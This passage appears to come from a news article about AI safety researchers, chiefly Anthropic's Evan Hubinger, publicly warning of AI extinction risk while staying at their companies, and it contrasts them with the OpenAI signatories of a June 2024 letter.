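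Others now give warnings without leaving their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Hubinger criticized his industry under his own name while working in it, which none of the four then-current OpenAI employees who signed the June 2024 letter had been willing to do.
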